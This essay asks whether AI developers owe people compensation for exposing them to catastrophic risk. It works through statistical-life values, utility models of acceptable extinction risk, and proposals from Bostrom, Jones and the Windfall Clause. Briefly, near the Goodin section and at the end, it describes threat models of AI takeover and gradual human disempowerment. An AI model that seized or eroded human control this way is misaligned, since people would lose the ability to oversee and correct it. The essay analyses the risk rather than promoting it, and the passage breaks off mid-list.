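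Economists estimate how much people must be paid to accept a risk of death by asking them or by observing their choices. Suppose roofers earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers on the ground, and their yearly chance of dying at work is one in 10,000 higher. They are accepting the added risk at a rate of $10 million per expected death, though none of them has agreed to die for that sum and few would.

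The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The health department's figure is almost the same, at $14.1 million, but with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). Agencies also disagree about method. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance it had published two years earlier, partly because it thought the guidance seemed to inflate the benefits of regulation.

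### What a 1% risk comes to

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) values a life at a round $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person who faces it. For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. The Transportation Department's figure of $14.2 million would raise the amount to $142,000 per person and about $48 trillion in total.

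The offers developers and politicians have discussed are far smaller. The table shows how large a risk each offer would cover at $10 million per expected death.

| Payment | Amount per American | Risk of death it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 5% stake, paid out in full | About $125, once | 1 in 80,000 |
| Yearly dividend from Sanders's fund | About $1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 each year |
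| A basic income of $1,000 a month | $12,000 a year | About 1 in 830 each year |
| Sanders's whole $7 trillion fund, paid out in full | About $20,600, once | About 1 in 490 |

OpenAI's stake would cover roughly the risk an average American faces on the road in five or six weeks. A basic income of $1,000 a month would take eight years and four months to reach $100,000, and nearly twelve years to reach $142,000. Those times assume that the companies create no new risk in the meantime. If they added another 1% every year, the shortfall would grow by $88,000 a year.

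Someone who thinks AI has only a one-in-a-million chance of killing her should consider $10 a fair price for that risk and OpenAI's $125 generous. Much of the disagreement about how much developers owe therefore comes from different estimates of how dangerous AI is.

At the other extreme, Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10 to 25 percent risk of catastrophe implies a payment of $1 million to $2.5 million per person, assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone. Even the lower figure would come to $340 trillion for the US alone, far more than the total wealth of American households. But the multiplication is unreliable for a risk that large, whoever is paying.

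### Why the multiplication fails for large risks

Roofers' wages show how much extra money people want for accepting a chance of death of about one in 10,000. As the risk grows, people want more money for each additional percentage point, because they are less likely to be alive to spend it and because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. The wages therefore don't show that someone would play Russian roulette for $1.7 million, the price of a one-in-six chance of death at the roofers' rate.

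Take a woman who spends $40,000 a year, and call that amount *c*. Let *u*(*c*) be her utility, meaning how good a year of life is for her at that level of spending, and count being dead as zero. A developer exposes her to a one-off chance *d* of dying now, and will multiply her spending by *k* for the rest of her life if she survives. She does at least as well on average as she would have done without the deal if:

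(1 − *d*) × *u*(*kc*) ≥ *u*(*c*)

The left side is her chance of surviving multiplied by the value of a richer year. The right side is the value of a year as things are. The number of years she has left would multiply both sides, so it cancels out.

How large *k* has to be depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to her. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 1, her utility is *logarithmic*, so every doubling of her spending adds the same amount of utility, and there is no upper limit. If it is 2, her utility is *bounded*, meaning that no amount of money can raise it past a certain level. Going from $40,000 to $80,000 a year then adds as much utility as going from $80,000 to infinity would.

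The bounded case puts a ceiling on the risks that money can make up for. Measure her spending in units of what she spends now, so that *c* = 1. With a coefficient of 2, her utility is *u*(*c*) = *B* − 1/*c*, where *B* is the level she would approach with unlimited money. To find *B*, let *v* be the value of a year of her life in units of yearly spending. Economists calculate *v* by dividing the utility of a year by the utility that one more unit of spending would add at the current rate. At *c* = 1 that rate is 1, so *v* = *B* − 1, and *B* = *v* + 1. The rest takes three steps:

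1. Her condition for accepting becomes (1 − *d*)(*v* + 1 − 1/*k*) ≥ *v*.
2. However large *k* is, 1/*k* stays above zero, so the left side is always less than (1 − *d*)(*v* + 1).
3. No *k* can therefore satisfy the condition unless (1 − *d*)(*v* + 1) is more than *v*, which means that *d* must be less than 1/(*v* + 1).

Jones (2023, *The A.I. Dilemma*) takes *v* to be about 6. He spreads the $10 million value of a life over the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left, so a year is worth $250,000, about six times consumption per person of $40,000. The ceiling is then one in seven, or about 14%, and no payment is enough for a risk that large or larger.

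With logarithmic utility, the condition becomes (1 − *d*)(*v* + ln *k*) ≥ *v*. Because logarithmic utility has no upper limit, a large enough *k* satisfies this condition for any risk short of certain death. The next table shows the extra spending the woman would need every year for life.

| One-off risk of death | Simple multiplication | Logarithmic utility | Bounded utility (coefficient of 2) |
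|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,400 | $2,500 | $2,600 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $14,900 | $18,500 |
| 10% | $24,000 | $37,900 | $80,000 |
| 14% | $33,600 | $66,200 | $1.7 million |
| 25% | $60,000 | $256,000 | No amount |
| 50% | $120,000 | $16 million | No amount |

At a 1% risk, the three methods nearly agree, so $100,000 is a reasonable figure (about $2,500 a year for 40 years). At 10% their results are far apart, and at 25%, the top of Amodei's range, the payment depends heavily on which method is right.

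A basic income makes up for more risk here than in the earlier table because it lasts for life. If the woman received $12,000 a year on top of the $40,000 she would have spent anyway, her spending would rise by 30%. With bounded utility, that makes up for a one-off risk of about 3.7%. But if the same $12,000 only replaced part of a salary she had lost to AI, she would be no richer than before, and the money would make up for none of the risk.

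### How firm is the 14% ceiling?

Updating Jones's inputs alone changes the ceiling little. The health department's $14.1 million, spread over 40.7 remaining years, makes a year worth about $346,000, and Jones's later paper puts consumption per person at $56,000, so *v* is still about 6. However, Kearsley also calculates the value of a year assuming that people care less about years further in the future. Discounting future years at 3% a year makes a year worth $611,000, which raises *v* to about 11 and lowers the ceiling to just over 8%.

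The choice of coefficient matters more. A coefficient of 3 would lower the ceiling to about 8% even with *v* at 6, and a coefficient of 1.5 would raise it to 25%. Jones points out that many economics papers use values above 1. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also prefer bounded utility, but warn that economists usually choose the coefficient to describe how people spread their spending over time. Nobody has shown that the same number describes how willing people are to gamble with human survival.

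Still, a ceiling on utility seems more plausible than no ceiling. With logarithmic utility, the woman should be happy to take a coin flip that would pay her $16 million a year on heads and kill her on tails. Some people might accept, but most would presumably refuse however much more the developer offered.

The highest risk that money can compensate for also differs between rich and poor. If everyone has the same bounded utility, the limit is 29% for someone who spends half the average and 7% for someone who spends twice the average. Jones concludes more generally that poorer people would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards. If that is true, a developer could buy poor people's agreement most cheaply, but it would be unfair to infer that they were owed less.

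### What Jones's models add

*The A.I. Dilemma* is about when a society should use a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. With logarithmic utility, the best policy is to run AI for 40 years, which carries a one-in-three chance of extinction and makes people 55 times richer if they survive. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best policy in either case is not to use AI at all. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

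His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking for various benefits.

| What AI delivers if nobody dies | Nearly logarithmic utility | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
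| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and half the yearly death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2, people would accept a risk of at most 7.1% in exchange for infinite wealth, half the ceiling above. The figure is lower because people in Jones's model would have grown steadily richer without AI, so they gain less from becoming infinitely rich now.

Longer lives are the main exception. Someone with 40 years left who faces a 10% risk of dying today loses four years on average. If the same technology gave survivors another four and a half years, she would come out slightly ahead without any payment. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as in the same units, so extra years don't lose value the way extra money does as people get more of it. Longer life is probably the best thing developers could offer in return for the risk, though it would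 do little for an 80-year-old who died before the cures arrived.

These limits are for a whole society, and they assume that everyone shares in the growth. A person who got none of it would have no reason to accept any risk. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk further.

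In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will go ahead and considers how much to spend on making it safer. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts that 4% was the right amount. In the main scenario of his January draft, AI carries a one-off 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even with no weight on future generations, he calculates an ideal budget of 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

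That figure looks too high. In the model, income is $56,000 per person, so 15.8% comes to about $88,000 each over ten years. On the draft's assumptions, that spending would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The draft seems to count ten years of spending as only one year of lost consumption.

The working paper that Jones released later in 2025 makes the more modest claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk by a little under a tenth of a percentage point. Whether safety spending can do that is an open question. The same reasoning applies to money that a developer might otherwise send out in cheques. If $8,500 of safety work per person lowered the risk by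 a full tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth as much to each person as $10,000 in cash.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that most production is a chain of tasks in which the slowest task holds back the rest, so the large economic gains arrive only after AI has taken over nearly all the tasks. An attacker, however, needs to break only one link. AI that is superb at writing software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab long before it makes everyone rich. In that case, people would face much of the risk before there was enough new wealth to pay them for it.

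### Paying for safety and being paid for danger

Agencies such as the health department base their figures on *willingness to pay*, the most that people would pay to become safer. A debt should instead be measured by *willingness to accept*, the least they would take to put up with the danger. If the retired teacher beside the chemical works has a right not to live next to explosives, the owners have to buy that right from her at a price she accepts. It makes sense to calculate how much she would pay them to move the explosives only if she has no such right.

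For small risks the two amounts are close. With bounded utility, the woman who spends $40,000 a year would pay up to about $2,300 a year to remove a 1% risk and would want about $2,600 a year to accept one. At 10% she would pay at most $15,000 a year but would want $80,000. At 25% she would pay $24,000 to remove the risk, but no payment would be enough for her to accept it. She can't pay more than she has, but there is no limit on what she can demand. In experiments, the gap is often wider than this theory predicts, even for ordinary goods such as coffee mugs. Since nobody asked people before exposing them to AI risk, a payment based on willingness to pay would probably be too small.

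Unlike the woman in the formula, real people don't always accept a risk more readily when they are offered more money. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss community that was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository. When asked whether they would accept it, 50.8% said yes. The survey then repeated the question with a yearly payment of about $2,175 to $6,525 for each resident, and acceptance fell to 24.6%. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who refused, only one person accepted.

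Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is that many residents had been willing to host the site as a civic duty, because Switzerland had to put its waste somewhere. In their view, the offer of money turned this duty into a sale that residents didn't want to make. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* reports a weaker version of this result from a survey in the United States, where offering residents rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years didn't significantly reduce opposition to a repository at Yucca Mountain. Residents' views depended more on the danger to future generations and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely.

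These results may not fully apply to AI. Few people think they have a civic duty to accept a risk of extinction so that a company can release a better model, so there may be less goodwill for a payment to drive out. The Nevada finding seems more relevant. If people don't trust a developer to run its laboratory safely, a larger payment may do little to change their minds, and an inspector they trust might do more.

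Polling on AI offers little help in setting the price. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, yet only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. If those 27% meant what they said and had bounded utility, no sum of money could compensate them. Perhaps they gave a quick answer to an alarming question, or believe it but think nothing can be done. The poll measured how likely they thought extinction was, not how much risk they would accept or for what payment.

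### People the price leaves out

The $34 trillion covers only Americans. At the same rate, a 1% risk to eight billion people would come to $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Economists would normally use lower values in poorer countries, since people with less money pay less for safety. If the value of a life rises in proportion to income, as Kearsley assumes when projecting future US values, then someone in a country with a twentieth of American income would get $5,000 for the 1% risk that earns an American $100,000. That difference is hard to defend when a rich company in another country has imposed the risk and both people stand to lose their lives, though the lower value may be sensible for a poor country deciding how much to spend on its own road safety.

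The sum leaves out future people. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, and some philosophers, known as longtermists, think this is by far the worst thing about it. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments don't need to settle that question before acting, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They also think a policy based entirely on the long-term future would demand greater sacrifices from people alive now than any democracy could ask for.

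This is a good reply when the question is how much to spend on safety, because the interests of the living are enough to justify a large budget. It is less helpful for compensation. People who haven't been born can't be paid, and paying their ancestors doesn't obviously compensate them. Counting their interests also reduces the risk worth taking for greater wealth. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the largest extinction risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, with a coefficient of 2 and no improvement in death rates. With no discounting, it falls to zero.

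### Losses that money can't replace

The formula treats a person as compensated once she is as well off overall as she was before. Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, argues that this fails to distinguish two kinds of compensation. *Means-replacing* compensation gives people another way to pursue the goals they already had, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg. *Ends-displacing* compensation gives them something else to enjoy instead, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement. An economist who looks only at overall satisfaction has no reason to prefer one kind to the other if both fully restore that satisfaction.

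Goodin thinks replacing means is morally better, and he finds that public policy mostly follows the same preference. Governments provide blind people with readers and talking books. A monogamous society doesn't let a blind man take a second wife, even if that would make him happier overall, because a second marriage has nothing to do with his blindness. Goodin concludes that a government can't make an otherwise wrongful policy permissible by paying the people it harms if it can offer them only substitutes for what they cared about.

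Money can sometimes replace the means when the loss of safety is small. If the explosives store adds one in 10,000 to the teacher's yearly risk of death, the owners could pay for a safer car and better smoke alarms, which might leave her about as safe as before. Larger risks are much harder to offset. A 40-year-old American has roughly a 3% chance of dying in the next ten years from all causes. To offset a 1% risk from AI, she would have to eliminate a third of everything else that might kill her in that decade. Eliminating all of it would not offset a 10% risk. Once the risk from AI exceeds her other risks, money can only make her life more pleasant while it lasts, like the cruise in Goodin's example. Medical advances that lengthened her life would be a better replacement, but only gains beyond what she could have expected without AI would count.

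She also cares about things besides her own survival. Extinction frightens parents partly because their children would die too, and a larger income doesn't give them another way to protect their children from an AI catastrophe.

*The Irreplaceability of Place* applies Goodin's distinction to people from small island states who may lose their homelands. It argues that both kinds of compensation fail for a homeland, whose value lies partly in its history and in what its people hold sacred, and that offering them substitute pleasures can add to the harm. Permanent loss of human control over the future could be a similar loss on a much larger scale. Suppose AI systems took over and kept everyone alive and comfortable, but never let people make an important decision again. An estimate based on the value of a statistical life would put the cost of this at zero, because nobody would have died.

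## The argument that sharing AI's gains repays everyone for the risk

A payment for taking a risk can be fair even if it could never make up for the worst outcome. An extra $1,000 a year may be fair pay for the danger of a roofer's job, even though it wouldn't compensate his widow if he fell to his death. Someone could defend AI dividends in the same way. Nobody can compensate humanity for extinction, but developers could give everyone a large enough share of AI's rewards to make the risk worth bearing, and the same money would support people who lose their jobs.

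Most work close to this argument is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom or by researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he ran at Oxford until it closed in 2024. They don't say that one dividend would settle both debts, so anyone who wants the full argument has to assemble it from several proposals.

### The girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people's mental abilities in general, she shares the danger with the people who built it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call this a *risk externality*, after the economic term for an activity's effect on outsiders. They think fairness entitles her to "some commensurate portion of the benefits" if things turn out well.

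They extend the idea to other dangers in a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them. This matters most when full compensation after the harm would be impossible because the victim would be dead or the person responsible couldn't pay. But they also warn against charging for risks while ignoring benefits. Suppose a laboratory's vaccine research exposes its neighbours to a risk valued at $10 million, earns the laboratory $5 million, and gives the public $50 million in health benefits for free. If the laboratory had to pay for the risk and got no credit for the health benefits, it would close, and the public would lose far more than it gained. This warning supports the single-repayment view because it is a reason to count the free benefits people get from AI against the danger.

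Bostrom and colleagues give different reasons for helping people who lose their jobs, though. They list the share everyone should get for bearing the risk under "universal benefit". They put income guarantees under a separate heading, "epsilon-magnanimity", the idea that a fantastically rich society should spend at least a tiny fraction of its wealth on things few people object to except for their cost. For example, they calculate that the world could give everyone $40,000 a year with 5% of its output if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size.

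They also argue that sharing would work as insurance. Nobody knows yet who will own the most valuable AI, and most people would rather be sure of a decent income than have a small chance of an enormous one. Most of them would therefore benefit from agreeing now to share the gains, just as householders insure against fire before they know whose house will burn.

If engineers proved that AI could never cause a catastrophe, the girl would lose her claim to compensation for the risk, but the arguments from insurance and generosity would be as good as before. Nothing in the paper rules out a government putting all the money in one cheque, but the government would have more than one reason for sending it.

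It is also unclear what her share should be proportional to. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the paper, takes the idea to be that people forced to take a risk should get a share of any reward. On that reading, the girl is like an involuntary investor who has put in her life, much as Aristotle's business partners put in their money, and should receive part of the profits. But investors get nothing when a venture earns nothing. If two developers each expose her to a 1% risk of death and only one makes money, only that one owes her a share, whereas both would owe her the same amount if the debt were for the danger itself.

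### Windfalls and shares

Bostrom had already written about sharing the benefits in *Superintelligence* (2014). His *common good principle*, as quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading guide to the book, is that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and according to moral ideals that many people hold. Bostrom also argues in the book that since everyone shares the risk, fairness requires at least that everyone share the upside. The principle itself is broader and vaguer, so a project could satisfy it by curing diseases without sending anyone any money.

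*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) makes a more definite proposal. Before anyone knew which AI company would succeed, a company would sign a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The paper sketches a scale that works like income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything higher.

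They give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion a year, or $61 per person if shared equally among eight billion people.

Their four main reasons for the Clause are lost jobs, inequality, social instability and the good example it would set. They mention risk only in the conclusion, where they write that huge profits for a few companies would be undesirable because humanity "will have borne the risk of innovations along the way", and because mass unemployment might accompany them. That sentence comes closer than any other to joining the two grounds, although they don't say there that one payment would settle both. In a longer report, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe,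 Cihon and colleagues (2020) say the money could "compensate those rendered faultlessly unemployed" and describe it as a sort of "unemployability insurance". None of the four ethical and policy motivations they discuss is a debt for exposure to danger.

In his 2019 talk *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe said the project served Bostrom's common good principle. He presented the wealth as something to share if humanity first avoids the worst risks, and he said the project dealt with the benefits of advanced AI, not with who should control it.

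The Clause would also be worth very little to people today. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that American company law would permit it because the promise costs so little on average. For a company with a 1% chance of earning the windfall, they estimate the present cost at about $649 million. The promise can't be worth much more to the public than it costs the company, and $649 million divided among eight billion people is about eight cents each. A company closer to a windfall now would be promising more. But the money would go wherever it did the most good or best relieved the harms of AI, so the girl in Azerbaijan might get none of it.

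In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that the companies building AGI should sell shares to people and governments all over the world while working under government safety rules. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Bostrom likes this plan because it relies on well-established property rights, gives rival countries a stake in the project's success, and has a realistic chance of happening. He also thinks it would spread ownership less unequally than a project run by the US government, but he doesn't argue for it as a way to repay people for the risk.

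Under Bostrom's plan, the girl would have to buy her shares. If she pays $100 for shares worth $100, she has made an investment, and nobody has compensated her for the risk. He notes that charities or governments could buy shares for people who can't afford them, but then those buyers would be paying for a danger that the developers created.

The cryptographer Wei Dai objected on an online forum that the plan would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for making human extinction more likely. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, which describes the exchange, Bostrom answered that we don't tax people now for increasing existential risk, and that it might be bad to punish them financially for following the incentives at the time. He thought moral praise and blame were better tools, but he would accept higher taxes as long as they didn't approach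 100%.

Bostrom's answer is a reasonable defence against confiscation. But a developer could keep its property and still owe money for the danger, just as a court can make a factory owner pay for his neighbour's roof without taking away his factory. Dai's objection also shows why a small share of the profits is a strange way to make amends. If a developer gives the public 5% of its shares, its founders and investors can become vastly richer than the people they put at risk. That might be acceptable if they were all business partners who had agreed to it.

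### The argument in five steps

The whole argument, in its strongest form, goes like this:

1. AI developers owe something to each person they expose to catastrophic risk without that person's agreement.
2. They can pay with other goods, such as money or medicine.
3. A share of AI's gains is worth at least as much to each person as the expected loss from the risk.
4. A benefit can pay a debt whatever the reason for giving it.
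5. So a dividend introduced because of job losses, if it gives each person such a share, also repays everyone for the risk.

People who believe developers owe nothing until someone is hurt will reject the first premise. But it is plausible that exposing people to unreasonable risk wrongs them even if they are never hurt, so the rest of the argument is worth examining.

### Paying people before anything happens

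Hazard pay supports the second premise. The US military pays troops up to $225 a month extra for serving where they face imminent danger. A soldier who comes home unharmed keeps the money, and nobody thinks the military overpaid her. So it can be proper to pay someone for a risk before it causes harm, and even if it never does.

But the army pays her specifically for the danger, and the payments stop when she leaves the dangerous area. If she loses a leg in an explosion, she can still claim disability benefits. The army also can't refuse to reimburse her moving expenses by pointing to her danger pay, even if that pay exceeded the expenses. And she volunteered, unlike the girl in Azerbaijan.

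These differences show that an employer who pays for danger normally treats that payment as separate from anything else it owes. They don't rule out money as compensation, at least for small risks.

### Is the gamble worth taking for everyone?

Bostrom (2026) defends the third premise in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The condition is ageing and everything else people now die of. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

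In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises people's life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%. Suppose someone with 40 years left would live another 1,400 if AI cured ageing. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 she would give up. Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model leaves out who gets the benefits and gives the thousandth year of life the same weight as the coming year, so he goes on to more complicated models.

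If a cure for ageing is likely, and everyone could have it, AI might be a good bet for most people alive today even at a risk of several per cent. This is a much better argument than pointing to a cheque for $1,000. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström sees things to admire in Bostrom but calls the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he is among the people a cure could help, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65 and doesn't want to take the bet now.

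A surgeon would respect his refusal and consider whether the patient could safely wait. If ten more years of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 2%, a 20-year-old American should wait, because she has only a little over a 1% chance of dying during those years. An 80-year-old is more likely than not to die in that time, so he may prefer to go ahead. A developer can't expose one of them to the risk without exposing the other. If it goes ahead, the 20-year-old may still be better off than if nobody had ever built AI, but she will have run an extra risk because other people didn't want to wait.

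The gamble is attractive here because it offers extra life, which a cash dividend provides only if people can use it to buy the life-extending treatment. The comparison between a long life, an ordinary one and death also leaves out a future in which a few people control the AI and everyone else lives at their mercy. People might survive in that future but never receive the promised benefits.

### Three people and the same $12,000

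The third premise requires AI to make each person better off, so a gain on average is not enough. Suppose developers fund a dividend of $12,000 a year for three Americans who all face a one-off 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. A fair price for that risk is about $2,500 a year for life, at the rate worked out for a woman who spends $40,000 a year. For simplicity, the same price applies to all three.

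The first is a paralegal who has lost a $45,000 job to AI and can't find another. The second is a retired teacher whose pension hasn't changed. The third is an electrician who now earns $20,000 a year more because he wires data centers.

| | Change in earnings because of AI | Dividend | What is left once the dividend has made good any lost wages | Compared with a fair price for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
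| Paralegal | −$45,000 | $12,000 | Nothing, and she is still $33,000 short | $35,500 short |
| Retired teacher | None | $12,000 | $12,000 | $9,500 more |
| Electrician | +$20,000 | $12,000 | $12,000, or $32,000 counting his higher pay | $9,500 or $29,500 more |

All three face the same danger, so they should get about the same compensation for it. But the electrician has at least $12,000 to count as payment for the risk, while the paralegal has nothing left. Cheaper services and better medicine would help her too, but they would have to be worth $35,500 a year to her just for her to break even.

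A defender of single repayment could reasonably reply that losing to a competitor is usually no wrong, so the developer may owe the paralegal nothing for her job. All of her $12,000 can then count towards the risk, and it more than covers the $2,500. This rescues the claim that the developer has paid her for the danger, but it gives up the claim that the dividend also deals with her lost job, since only $9,500 would remain to replace $45,000 in wages. The third premise is also about what she gains from AI compared with what she stands to lose. Whoever is to blame, she is $33,000 a year poorer and might also be killed.

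### Does it matter what the money is for?

The fourth premise sounds right because a payer's motives usually don't matter, but it does matter whether the payment was for the debt at all. If a man owes his sister $500 for a bicycle and pays up only because their mother nagged him, he has still paid. But if he gives her $500 as a wedding present, he still owes her for the bicycle unless they agree otherwise.

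Developers and politicians have offered dividends for job losses as help for workers or as a share in prosperity. No one has asked the public to accept them in exchange for bearing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

A better version of the argument doesn't need this premise. It relies on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's test, under which a risk can be fair if it is part of an arrangement that benefits the people exposed to it. A hospital's helicopter might crash on the neighbours, but it would also carry them to hospital if they had a heart attack, so the hospital never owed them anything for the risk. If AI's gains reached everyone in this way, the exposure might be fair from the start, and there would be no need to settle what a dividend was meant to pay for.

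This is probably the best form of the single-repayment view, and it fits what Bostrom and his co-authors say about fairness and the girl in Azerbaijan, but it is also harder to satisfy. The neighbours can rely on the helicopter while they live with the risk. A dividend that Congress creates ten years after the exposure can't have made the exposure fair at the time, although it might make up for some of the unfairness later. The Windfall Clause does better on timing because companies would sign it in advance. But eight cents is hardly enough to make an unfair risk fair, and the paralegal would still be worse off.

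### Lost jobs without danger, and danger without lost jobs

The two debts are separate, because someone can owe one without the other. On many roads, cameras that read number plates have replaced toll collectors. A toll company may owe something to the collectors it dismissed, but it owes nobody anything for catastrophic risk, because its cameras pose none. The retired teacher has no job to lose but could die in an AI catastrophe, so she could be owed compensation for the risk alone.

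A defender can set aside number-plate readers and reply that the most capable AI systems threaten jobs and lives through the same general abilities, so developers impose both burdens together. That is true, but one act can create more than one debt. A lorry driver who skids through a wall and into a parked car owes the owners of both, and paying for the wall doesn't settle what he owes for the car.

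Job losses and catastrophe can each occur with or without the other, which makes four combinations. The table assumes that exposure to catastrophic risk creates a debt, and that developers pay a dividend tied to unemployment or AI profits.

| What happens | Displacement debt | Risk debt | The dividend | A separate payment for the risk, made in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes many jobs and there is no catastrophe | Large, and due to the people who lost work | Due to everyone for the exposure | Pays out, perhaps generously | Everyone keeps it, like the soldier who comes home safely |
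| AI takes few jobs and there is no catastrophe | Small or zero | The same | Pays little, or never starts | Everyone keeps it |
| AI takes many jobs and then causes a catastrophe | Large, and survivors still have their claims | The same, and survivors can claim damages for the harm itself | Pays until the catastrophe, then probably stops | People had the use of it beforehand |
| AI takes few jobs and causes a catastrophe | Small or zero | The same, and survivors can claim damages for the harm itself | May never have paid anyone anything | People had the use of it beforehand |

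The dividend changes from row to row, but the debt for exposure is the same in all four because it depends on the danger people faced, not the outcome. Supporters of a single repayment tend to picture the first row, where AI creates great wealth, takes a lot of jobs and kills nobody. In that case, a large dividend could plausibly compensate many people for the risk.

In the second row, the danger passes while AI remains a useful tool that replaces few workers. Anthropic's benefits, which depend on high unemployment, wouldn't start. People would have lived through the same danger as in the first row and might get nothing for it.

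The last row describes a plausible case that is worse for the argument. Jones, the economist who models extinction risk, expects the great economic gains only after AI can do nearly everything, but an attacker may need AI to be good at just one thing. A catastrophe could therefore come before there was any windfall to share, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to receive a share.

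### A better fit for the risk than for the jobs

The single-repayment view is right that a universal payment is a suitable way to compensate people for the risk. Everyone who receives it is in danger, whereas few have lost a job to AI so far. Equal payments also suit an equal danger better than they suit unequal losses of income. Developers have been offering universal dividends mainly as an answer to job losses, but they might have a stronger case for offering them as compensation for the risk.

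A dividend would have to reach people outside the United States to repay everyone for the risk, since by Bostrom's figures a dividend for Americans alone would miss 95.8% of the people exposed.

A single universal payment could cover both debts if it were big enough, but it would be very wasteful. To make the paralegal whole and pay her for a 1% risk, it would have to be $47,500 a year. Paying that to each of 267 million American adults would cost about $12.7 trillion a year, around two fifths of what the country produces. Suppose instead that a million people have each lost a $45,000 job. Replacing their wages would cost $45 billion a year, and a separate payment of $2,500 to every adult would cost about $670 billion. Together, the two schemes would cost roughly $710 billion, about an eighteenth as much, and leave the paralegal just as well off.

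The advantage of separate payments shrinks as more people lose their jobs. If 80 million people had lost $45,000 each, the separate schemes would cost about $4.3 trillion, a third as much as the single payment. In the world Bostrom and his co-authors imagine, where 5% of output gives everyone $40,000 a year and superb health care, a government might sensibly stop checking how much each person had lost. Most people would be so much better off that few would care whether the money was for a lost job or for the risk. But the world economy would have to grow at least fiftyfold first, and people are bearing the risk now.

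## When sharing the gains makes catastrophe more or less likely

Replacing toll collectors with cameras eliminates jobs without endangering anyone. But some researchers think that if AI replaced nearly all workers, the loss of work could lead to catastrophe, because people would lose the power that makes governments and companies look after them. If they are right, a basic income might make catastrophe less likely as well as support people who have lost their jobs. It might also make catastrophe more likely, by leaving everyone dependent on whoever pays it.

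### How losing jobs could mean losing control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI system rebels and nobody releases a plague. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these institutions have never been able to run without people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

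AI could remove that dependence in stages:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, and companies that keep human staff lose business to companies that don't.
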